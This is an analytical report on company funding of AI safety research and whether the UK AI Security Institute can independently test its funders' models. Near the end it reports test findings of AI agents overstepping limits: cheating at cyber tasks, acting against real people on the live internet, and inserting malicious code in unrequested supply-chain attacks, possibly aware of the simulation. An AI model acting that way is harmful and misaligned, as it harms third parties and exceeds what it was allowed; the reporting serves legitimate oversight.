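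Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, raised a different problem in *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a Seattle Times article reprinted by Government Technology. He said researchers who wanted to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply, and would then miss a public programme unusually well suited to their work. He also told VentureBeat that Amazon was able to "piggyback" on NSF's peer review and should simply give NSF the money. His complaint that Amazon would gain insight into who applied was weaker, because the rules gave it only totals until NSF had chosen the winners.

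Sarah T. Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on Twitter that she would love a share of the funding but compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. The critics had in mind a recent case in which Amazon disputed the methods of two researchers, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had found that its facial recognition product was worse than its rivals at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people.

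NSF replied to Benkler in an email, which AIwire printed in full in *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. NSF repeated that Amazon would not select proposals, that the results would be open, and that Amazon's researchers would take part only with a team's consent. This was a good answer to the fear that Amazon would choose the winners, but it did not address how the questions were framed or the researchers who stayed away.

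Brookings later found no reason to believe that NSF had lost its independence. The grantees it contacted had no concerns about selection, although they were unlikely to know much about people who had decided not to apply. Brookings also noted the wording about acceptance and pointed out that large technology companies would benefit if the public trusted AI more. It still preferred this arrangement to companies funding academics directly. Brookings disclosed that NSF and Amazon were among its donors.

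Nobody appears to have published an independent study of what the programme funded. Of the 11 projects that NSF (2021) announced and the 13 from 2022, about a third are mainly about medicine, education, courts or public services. NSF's short descriptions don't name any company's product as a subject. One team is organising members of the public to audit AI systems, which could expose faults at Amazon or elsewhere. Columbia Engineering described another team as designing algorithms for auctions, pricing and marketing that are both fair and profitable, a topic very close to Amazon's business.

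The programme also helped to pay for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), a study of how people inside companies work on fairness. So Amazon's money did not entirely keep researchers from studying companies. There is no way to tell whether the list favours Amazon without comparing it with the rejected proposals or with a similar programme that had no company money.

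### Five routes of influence

A company can influence a fund's research in at least five ways, and a rule against company votes blocks only one of them.

| Route | Would a ban on company votes stop it? | What trace would it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to write the call | No | Drafts, minutes and the wording of the published call |
| Scoring applications | Yes, though reviewers may have company ties of their own | Score sheets, and awards that depart from the panel's ranking |
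| Deterring critical researchers from applying | No | Almost none, except in a survey of people who did not apply |
| Making projects depend on the company's credits or models | No | Methods sections, acknowledgements and refused requests for access |
| Raising hopes of future grants or jobs | No | Later grants and jobs on researchers' CVs |

*Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 documents from 23 funders of "AI for social good" projects worth about $410 million. The funders frequently asked for technical products and, with a few exceptions, expected teams to consult the affected communities only late in a project, after its scope was fixed. A team that wanted to ask a community whether it needed AI at all would have struggled to write a suitable proposal. But governments and foundations were among these funders too, so company money is not the only cause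 of narrow calls for proposals. The study did not check how the wording of the calls affected the projects that won funding.

Of the current funds, the multi-agent safety call gave a developer the clearest role in choosing the research questions, and the companies' own association would issue any new call from the AI Safety Fund. The Alignment Project is much less exposed to company influence because AISI's staff wrote its priorities. Anthropic and AWS were partners from the start and could have commented on drafts, but there is no public evidence that they did.

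The Alignment Project lets funders score applications, so it would benefit from a rule like NSF's. Such a rule would not address the reviewers' own interests, however. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked up 82 named reviewers of papers in leading journals. About 30% had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical, and alignment is a different field, but AISI could guard against the same problem by publishing its reviewers' company ties.

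Weber's concern, that company funding deters critics from applying, is the hardest to check. Suppose that 200 researchers are suited to a call, and 40 of them study the sponsor's failings. If everyone applies and a fair panel funds one in ten, about four of the critics will get funding. If half the critics refuse to apply, about two will. The critics who did apply would still succeed at the same rate as everyone else, so auditors of the panel would find nothing wrong.

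The Alignment Project's 800 applications show that company money did not put off researchers in general, but not whether it put off those most critical of AI companies. An advantage of a shared pipeline is that applicants could refuse money from a particular funder and still compete for the rest. NSF could not easily have offered that choice, since Amazon was supposed to pay part of every grant.

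Companies have far more to spend than universities. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

Social media researchers already depend on the companies they study for data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-sharing programme with Meta in which academics waited almost two years for data. Several papers later, they discovered that the data was missing nearly half of the users with known political preferences. There was no sign that Meta had done this deliberately. Dependence on companies had a more lasting effect on what researchers chose to study. Platforms gave them some data on what users did but very little on how the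 platforms' algorithms worked, so they mostly studied users.

Something similar could happen in alignment if developers offer only credits for sending requests to a model, because outsiders would then mostly study its replies. Cloud credits are less of a worry, since a team with some cash can rent similar computers from another provider.

A researcher who wants a company grant next year may soften a paper even if nobody asks them to. Many academics are in this position. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. One of its charts, reproduced in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), shows that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for or received money from such a company.

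NSF arguably encouraged this hope by telling applicants about Amazon's own research awards, which Weber called "completely bizarre and novel". In alignment, the hope is often for a job at an AI developer. Even Resolution's founders considered taking one.

CVs can reveal these ties, but other public records often miss them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined the CVs of journal editors who had handled social media papers and found that published funding statements and lists of company awards captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. To find out about such ties, a joint fund would have to ask its reviewers and grantees.

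### Questions that the calls leave out

A researcher who wanted to check whether three AI developers kept their promises to test models before release would have no obvious fund to apply to. The project would need interviews and documents but little computing, and might cost £100,000. The Alignment Project funds research on ways to align or control AI systems, the AI Safety Fund has mostly paid for tests and safeguards, and the multi-agent call excludes pure policy work. A researcher studying whether governments should halt the development of more capable models would have the same problem.

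The funds support research that could be awkward for developers. If an Alignment Project team proved that a widely used training method must fail on more capable models, the proof would be well within the fund's subject and would strengthen the case for a halt. The team could not use the grant to lobby for a halt, but it could publish the proof and let others draw the conclusion.

Funders that took no company money for similar work also chose technical research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is technical, and so is most of the work that Coefficient Giving is paying for at Resolution. Neither funder had an AI product of its own to protect. The Alignment Project's technical purpose is therefore enough to explain why it doesn't investigate companies' conduct, without assuming that its company funders influenced the choice.

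A fund's purpose explains gaps in its research less well in the case of the AI Safety Fund. Its founders wanted to help outsiders find faults in their models, and whether developers test those models properly is a closely related question. If the Frontier Model Forum commissioned many more tests of models but never a study of how its members use the results, the fund's purpose would not fully explain why that study was missing.

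A company can also affect a field by giving to funds whose research questions it already likes, without changing those questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a similar process "industrial selection", in which a company picks researchers whose views or methods suit it, pays them and leaves them alone. The researchers stay honest, but they publish more, win more promotions and train more students than their rivals. OpenAI could read AISI's priorities before it contributed, and no comparable joint fund appears to exist for research on AI companies' conduct.

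Some critics would go further and call alignment research a distraction, usually comparing it to the research on exercise and obesity that Coca-Cola funded. The comparison is weak because Coca-Cola's grants drew attention away from sugar and towards its customers' habits, while alignment research examines what might be wrong with the AI companies' own products. Alignment research also takes little away from studies of company conduct, since a mathematician working on proofs about AI systems would probably not otherwise do such studies. Benkler's remedy, separate public money for independent research, would fill the gap better than widening the Alignment Project to cover everything.

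### Studies of funding and topic choice

No study has yet tested whether joint funds change what alignment researchers work on. The closest is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic.

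Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems such as bias declined. Only 4% of the companies' papers were about high-stakes issues that arise once people use a model, including persuasion, misinformation and medical advice, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

If these results are right, joint alignment funds put public money into an area of safety that companies already favour. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the pattern as evidence that industry has affected the focus of safety research, which is too strong a conclusion. Strauss and colleagues compared authors' employers, not their funders, so their study can't show how a grant affects a university researcher. The gap between 4% and 6% is also small, and universities neglect the same high-stakes subjects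 nearly as much, perhaps because they can't get data on how people use commercial models.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues searched for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with such funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders.

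The sample provides little evidence about steering. Language processing and machine learning had the highest shares of company-funded papers, at 11% and 10%, but the average for all papers was also 10%, so company money was spread fairly evenly across subfields. A company could still prefer certain questions within a subfield, and alignment was too small before 2022 to be visible in such broad categories. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with none. So if company money favours certain questions, other researchers are more likely to read and build on the answers.

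The best evidence on research topics comes from outside AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records to see whether each author had recently received funding from any of four technology companies, written papers with their staff, or worked for them. They found at least one such tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text.

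The researchers then grouped the papers into five topics by the works they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The other three topics, including mental health, were close to the average. This pattern fits the idea that companies prefer studies of users to studies of their products. But that idea doesn't easily explain why company ties were near average in mental health research, which could be very damaging to a platform.

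The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't show company money had moved anyone from one topic to another. The companies may have funded people who were already studying misinformation, or those people may have needed the companies' help to run their experiments, while work on platform dynamics could be done without it. A company could also have noticed a good paper and then offered its author a grant, so that the tie came after the research.

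A field can also shift without any researcher changing topic. Suppose 50 researchers study how to train safe models and 50 study the conduct of AI companies. A company funds 20 people in the first group, and each of them trains one new researcher in the same subject. The field now has 70 people studying training and 50 studying company conduct, yet all of the original 100 would truthfully answer "no" if surveyed on whether money had changed their research.

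Better evidence would need a comparison in which the topic did not determine who paid. AISI could assign approved projects to OpenAI's money or the government's by lottery, then compare the topics and conclusions of the resulting papers. OpenAI should have no objection if it does not want to influence the choice. Its contribution covers only a few projects, however, so AISI would need several funding rounds to detect anything but a very large effect. Another option is to compare what the Alignment Project's 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out are studying in three years, though that would measure the effect of the whole fund rather than of the company money in it.

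## The view that company money buys standing

A company can gain from a joint fund even if an independent panel chooses every grant fairly. Its name appears beside a government's, and it can later cite the gift as proof that it behaves responsibly. Fair selection makes the gift more useful to the company, because people give less credit for research that a company picked itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company has great control over its own research, but that outsiders may consider that research less legitimate than independent work.

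There is no harm in people thinking better of a company that has paid for something good. The public loses only if this good opinion replaces something more valuable, for instance if ministers drop a plan for compulsory safety tests because the industry seems to be behaving well. Critics therefore need evidence both that companies get credit for their gifts and that this credit leads voters or officials to ask less of the companies.

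### How the government announced the gifts

In February 2026 the UK government put OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its press release about the Alignment Project, and both ministers quoted in it named the two companies. The Australian government's AI Safety Institute, which joined at the same time, and the new philanthropic and venture funders appeared only in a list of backers further down. OpenAI had given about a fifth of the fund, but Microsoft had given an undisclosed amount, so the companies' prominence clearly didn't depend on published sums.

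The timing helped the companies too. The government announced their support together with all 60 grants, on the last day of an international summit. OpenAI's money would cover about 12 average projects, but a casual reader could easily have associated the company with the whole £27 million, nearly five times what it gave. Any donor to a joint fund, including the charities, gets some of this benefit.

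The launch in July 2025 was more balanced. The UK government named no company in the headline, although it mentioned Amazon and Anthropic just below. Only two of the eight people it quoted worked for companies. In February it quoted two ministers and an OpenAI executive, but none of the researchers who had won grants. An innocent explanation is that famous names attract journalists and perhaps further donors.

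The government's claims about trust also changed. At the launch it wrote that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a benefit that depends on the research succeeding. In a February press release it described the initiative as "encouraging trust and public confidence in AI as it rewires public services". No project had reported results by then, so any rise in public confidence that week would have come from the announcement, not the research. Later in the release the government made the more careful claim that progress on alignment would boost confidence.

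OpenAI used its own announcement of the gift partly to defend how it releases products. It argued that "iterative deployment", in which a company releases gradually more capable models while strengthening its safeguards, helps to reveal problems early. Whether developers should work this way is also a question for regulators, and the gift gave OpenAI a favourable occasion to make its case. Still, a press announcement is weak evidence of political use. Stronger evidence would be a company citing its gift in a submission opposing a new law, or telling investors that such gifts reduced the risk of regulation.

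The Frontier Model Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as part of how companies were keeping their White House pledge on outside reporting of weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises. They averaged 34% on outside reporting, and half scored zero. Forum members tended to do better overall than other companies, so the fund may have been part of a real effort. But judging the industry by the fund alone would have given too good an impression of it.

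### What the critics said

City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*, published at the launch, said that the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence. It also said the government might be overstating its access to AI systems, because companies choose whether to let AISI test their models. The article attributed most of the criticism to unnamed researchers and critics, which makes the objections hard to weigh.

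Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, made a different objection. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), he welcomed the investment but argued that safety also depends on where a country keeps its data and who owns the infrastructure. He warned against relying on foreign technology giants that "exert undue influence" over how Britain governs its data. Boost has an interest in this argument, because Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft for cloud customers. His objection also applies more to AWS's computing credits than to OpenAI's cash, which doesn't oblige anyone to store data in a particular place.

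In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and the government were taking the project. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its $7.5 million gift was less than a thousandth of 1% of that. The comparison is harsh because a valuation isn't cash the company can spend, but the gift was certainly a small expense for OpenAI. Quinn also thought the grant to LawZero made the fund more credible.

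In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) objected to AISI's role as a funder because they were worried about overstretching its technical staff, not about flattering companies. They wanted the institute to concentrate on work that only it could do, and gave funding research as an example of what to avoid.

City AM, Boost and Quinn did not identify any law that the gifts had delayed or weakened. Their articles suggest, though, that companies cannot count on uncritical publicity. Both February headlines started with OpenAI and Microsoft, as the government's had, but the articles then questioned the companies' influence or sincerity.

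### Does voluntary action weaken support for regulation?

Political scientists have tested the more serious charge in other industries. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less supportive of strict regulation when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) that firms may do more than the law requires to persuade people that they are solving the problem and that expensive regulation is unnecessary.

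Later experiments found much less of this. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, reported two studies with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some also learned whether the company supported or opposed a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company noticeably better at persuading people for or against it.

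Kim and her colleagues then tried to make an effect as likely as possible. They chose insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and described Walmart's voluntary efforts as backed by an environmental charity. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Participants thought that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for regulation. They also thought that Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. The researchers also repeated the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which a whole industry takes part. It had no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among people who had taken in the information.

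The newer results suggest that a gift to an alignment fund is unlikely to change many voters' minds about AI laws, and few voters will have heard of the Alignment Project anyway. The effect on officials, who deal with the companies and draft the rules, is less certain. Malhotra and his colleagues included officials in their experiments, but Kim and her colleagues did not, and they acknowledged that they had learned little about whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators directly. The worry about joint funds is mainly about that kind of influence, so the reassuring results leave a large part of it untested.

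### How people judge research with a company partner

A company that joins a public research project to improve its image also risks making the project look worse. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested this with American adults recruited online. Each participant read about a proposed study of the health effects of trans fats. The researchers randomly assigned the study's partners from 15 possible combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a nonprofit, the Union of Concerned Scientists.

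The 526 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair they expected the research to be, answering questions such as whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. A second experiment with 627 people used the same design for a study of genetically modified grain. The table gives the average ratings for some of the combinations.

| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
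| Kellogg's and the government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Kellogg's, agency, university and nonprofit | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Agency, university and nonprofit, without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points across all the combinations in the first experiment and by 0.73 in the second. People who thought the research less fair were also less willing to use it in choosing their diet and less likely to want the government to pay attention to it.

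In a third experiment, 222 people described the partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. When the partnership included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it did not. About 30% of the Kellogg's group thought the other partners might keep the company in check.

These results fit the idea that a company gains standing from its partners. In the trans fats experiment, participants rated research by Kellogg's with all three partners almost a full point fairer than research by Kellogg's alone, but they rated the three partners' research higher when Kellogg's was not involved. The gain for Kellogg's was similar in the grain experiment, but there it could have been due to chance. A public body that takes company money may therefore lose some of its own credibility.

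In both experiments, adding the nonprofit raised perceived fairness, while adding the government agency had no clear effect. If people judge AI research the same way, OpenAI gains more from appearing beside independent charities and researchers than beside AISI.

Safeguards against bias made little difference to how fair people thought a partnership was. In a follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (2019), Besley and others told 1,263 people about partnerships with different safeguards. Keeping the university's researchers at arm's length from the other partners raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points, and an independent advisory board raised it by 0.28. A promise to publish all the data had no clear effect. Having Kellogg's as a partner lowered perceived fairness by about 1 to 1.3 points, depending on who else took part. In a second experiment with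 1,076 people, two or three safeguards worked no better than one.

The Alignment Project has an advisory board, and OpenAI promised not to influence selection. Judging by these experiments, neither safeguard would do much to reassure a sceptical reader, however well it worked. Some evidence suggests that people respond better when industry seems to act against its own interests. Árvai, Goto Gray and colleagues (2020) found that people saw advisory boards dominated by industry as legitimate only when those boards recommended stricter policies.

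This evidence may not apply to AI. Besley and his colleagues asked about imaginary food studies in which Kellogg's was a research partner, while OpenAI only helps to pay for the jointly funded alignment research. They also measured trust in the research, not in Kellogg's. People could distrust a study because a company was involved and still think better of the company for taking part.

### What surveys about AI add

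No experiment appears to have tested how people react to a company's gift to a joint AI fund. The nearest evidence comes from surveys. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among the other options, partnerships between several countries and partnerships between government and business together did better than either private firms or the US government. This suggests that a company can look more trustworthy as part of a partnership than on its own, but running an AI system is very different from paying for research.

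It is less clear whether a government's backing would add much trust. An American survey by Zhang and Dafoe from about 2018, described in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found that people trusted university researchers most to develop and manage AI, and trusted most technology companies slightly more than the federal government. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to say.

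Zhang and Dafoe's survey also raises doubts about the British government's argument that more trust will lead to more use of AI. Respondents' trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict whether they supported its development.

There is little sign that voluntary safety efforts have made Americans complacent. In the Verasight poll, 89% supported compulsory publication of safety tests and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Asked about the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% to protect the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports growing public suspicion of "safety-washing", meaning safety claims that companies make for appearances. Support for regulation might have been higher without the companies' efforts, but support for compulsory publication, at 89%, could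 not have been much higher.

### Two replies to the critics

Defenders of joint funds have a good argument that a company deserves thanks for paying for useful research, and that fewer companies would pay without it. Universities name buildings after donors for the same reason. If a friendly press release brings in £5.6 million for alignment research, the public has probably made a good bargain, provided that praise is all the company gets. But the argument only justifies recognition in proportion to the gift, and the government named Microsoft in the headline without publishing what the company had paid. AISI could fix this by listing every backer's contribution, with cash and credits shown separately.

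The other reply is that a company exposes itself to scrutiny when it becomes a public partner. Press coverage gives this some support. When Quinn reported OpenAI's gift, he reminded readers that an independent index had found that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, fell short of global safety standards.

Contributing to the fund does not oblige a company to submit anything to AISI for formal scrutiny. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly held back new models from the institute at the White House's request, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that it took 17 days to restore access. The episode isn't evidence of bad faith, because the companies were responding to their own government, but it shows that being a partner in the fund did not guarantee scrutiny when AISI wanted it.

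### Telling earned credit from a substitute for regulation

An experiment could separate the two fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign a few thousand members of the public and a few hundred officials to three groups. One group would read that OpenAI gave £5.6 million directly to universities, another that it gave the same sum through AISI, and the third would read nothing about a gift. Everyone would then rate how responsible OpenAI is and say whether the law should force developers to submit their models for testing. If the government's name lends OpenAI standing, the AISI group should rate the company as more responsible than the direct-gift group does. If people also treat that standing as a substitute for regulation, the AISI group should support the law less. Earned credit would look more like Coca-Cola's case, where the company's pledges improved its image but left support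 for the bottle bill about the same.

A company that pays into a fund and also supports binding rules is not using the gift as a substitute for regulation, at least not openly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced AI. This counts against the simplest version of the charge in Anthropic's case. But a company can support regulation in general and still resist the particular rule that would cost it most. Comparing what each backer told officials about specific proposals before and after it joined the fund would reveal more, as would checking whether it mentioned the gift.

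Officials' behaviour matters at least as much. If ministers cited the Alignment Project as a reason to postpone a law on model testing, that would be strong evidence for the critics, even if no company had asked for the delay. The critics' case would be much weaker if AISI criticised its backers as readily as it criticised developers that had paid nothing.

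## Whether a government institute can take money from companies whose models it tests

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contribute to a fund that AISI runs. AISI also tests leading AI models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and publishes some of the results. A company might therefore hope that contributing will get it a less critical report. AISI might also write one without being asked, because it wants the company to contribute again.

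AISI's job is to inform governments and developers, and it cannot approve or ban a model. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. The department also wanted it to provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

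A company therefore has less to gain from influencing AISI than from influencing a regulator, but it could still benefit. The department expected AISI's work to inform future rules on AI. In October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If ministers turned such advice into law, a company that had softened it would benefit for years. The press also treats AISI as an authority, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* called it a "watchdog".

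### Where the company money goes

OpenAI's £5.6 million may never have entered government accounts, because Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer the grant. A payment to AISI itself would be a payment to DSIT, the department it is part of.

Renaissance could have paid researchers itself or passed the money to DSIT to pay out alongside the government's own grants. OpenAI did not explain the route when it announced the grant, but the money probably bypassed DSIT. The Alignment Project's rules allow funders other than AISI to issue their own grant agreements. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) called the project "a funding consortium", which fits direct payment by Renaissance better. Renaissance's involvement also suggests direct payment, because a department would have little need of a philanthropy's help if it were simply accepting a payment.

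The sums are modest beside AISI's budget, which the institute's *About* page puts at £66 million a year. OpenAI's one-off grant equals 8.5% of that. AWS's cloud credits, at their face value of £5 million, bring the total to 16%, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions are unknown. More importantly, the fund pays outside researchers, so AISI's testers would have had their salaries and computers even if OpenAI had never contributed.

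AISI does gain from the fund in other ways. Its *About* page lists the ability to "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants among its resources, along with access to supercomputers and backing from the prime minister's office. A director who hoped to run another round would have a reason to keep the donors happy, though probably a weaker one now that AISI has dropped the second round.

British rules on gifts don't fit this arrangement well. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to accept gifts or other benefits that might reasonably seem to compromise their judgement, and under Treasury guidance, departments should record gifts they receive. A grant that passes from OpenAI through a philanthropy to a university laboratory may not count as a gift to either an official or a department. This route best protects AISI's budget from dependence on OpenAI, but it could also keep the money out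 of the records that Parliament or a journalist would check.

### Access, agreements and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the companies far more for access than for money. It has no legal power to demand a model before release. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and said that both had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic said it had let AISI test its systems at several stages of development.

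A company that dislikes one of AISI's reports could give the institute three days with its next model instead of three weeks. The company would lose almost nothing and could blame a tight launch schedule. AISI's next report would be thinner, and a register of gifts would not record the reduced access. There is no evidence that a company has punished AISI in this way, but AISI lost access in September 2026 at the White House's request, which showed how easily the arrangement can be interrupted.

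AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before either company contributed to the fund, so the contributions did not buy these testing relationships. AISI published a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model in November 2024, eight months before the fund opened, and one of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 14 months before OpenAI announced its grant.

The timing looks worse for Microsoft, which joined the fund in February 2026. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced a research partnership on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. But according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company made a similar agreement at the same time with AISI's American counterpart, which is not a partner in the fund. Google DeepMind expanded its research agreement with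 AISI in December 2025 without being a listed backer, so a company evidently doesn't need to pay into the fund to become AISI's research partner.

These partnerships create a separate conflict, because AISI helps companies repair the safeguards it tests. OpenAI credited the work with security improvements and with "increasing adoption of AI". The public is safer if AISI finds a flaw and the company fixes it before launch, but testers who have spent months improving a safeguard may be slow to conclude that it still doesn't work. AISI kept its sponsors off the Alignment Project's panel to avoid a conflict of interest, but it does not appear to have published a similar rule for its model testers.

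Many of AISI's staff came from the companies. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The institute could hardly test the most advanced models without people who had worked on them. These staff may be harder to mislead than career civil servants, but they may also have friends at their former employers or want to go back. Three of the fund's advisers also have ties to companies or grantees.

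The most serious complaint about a personal tie concerns ARIA, another public backer of the fund. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his post at ARIA. In the letter of 4 September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect confidence in ARIA's independence. Clifford does not run AISI's tests, but unlike a research grant to other people, a job with a company gives a person a direct interest in its success.

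### What AISI has published about its funders' models

AISI's publications from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that it is still willing to embarrass the companies. If their money had bought leniency, AISI should have become reluctant to do so.

In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least occasionally, by doing something forbidden or outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

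Two weeks later AISI disclosed a more serious incident in its own testing. Agents had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Civil Service World reported that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, and neither model was on sale in the form AISI had tested. The disclosure also embarrassed AISI, because it had failed to contain the agents. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

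The September report on GPT-6 Astra was probably the most damaging to a funder. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated world, and in 29.2% of runs it carried out a full supply-chain attack without being asked to, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never, on a smaller set of tests. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, clearer instructions reduced attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

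OpenAI had been a backer for seven months by then. In its safety overview, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than its predecessors, partly because users found it harder to trick into breaking its rules. AISI's result doesn't contradict that, since it is about what the model does without being tricked. But AISI published a comparison in which OpenAI's newest model looked worse than its older ones, though no law required it to publish anything.

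On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do.

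The December result is weaker evidence of independence than the September one. Though alarming, it matches OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability and is publicity for how powerful they are. A company might not mind such a report. OpenAI is much less likely to have welcomed the September finding that its model attacks outsiders without permission.

AISI has also published favourable results. It tested whether four leading models, including two from Anthropic, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. This isn't a sign of leniency, because an honest tester should sometimes find nothing wrong.

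### What outsiders cannot see

Published criticism can show that an institute sometimes criticises its funders, but not that it does so as often as it should. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year AISI makes 20 serious findings about funders' models and 20 about other companies' models, and publishes 8 of the first group and 16 of the second. Readers would see 8 damaging reports on OpenAI and Anthropic and might well conclude that AISI was fearless, although it had held back 12 others and treated its funders far more gently than their rivals.

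Some of AISI's findings stay private. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. Keeping a weakness secret until the company has fixed it is sensible, since an early report would help attackers. But outsiders have to take AISI's word that it withheld the details for security reasons and not to spare a company embarrassment.

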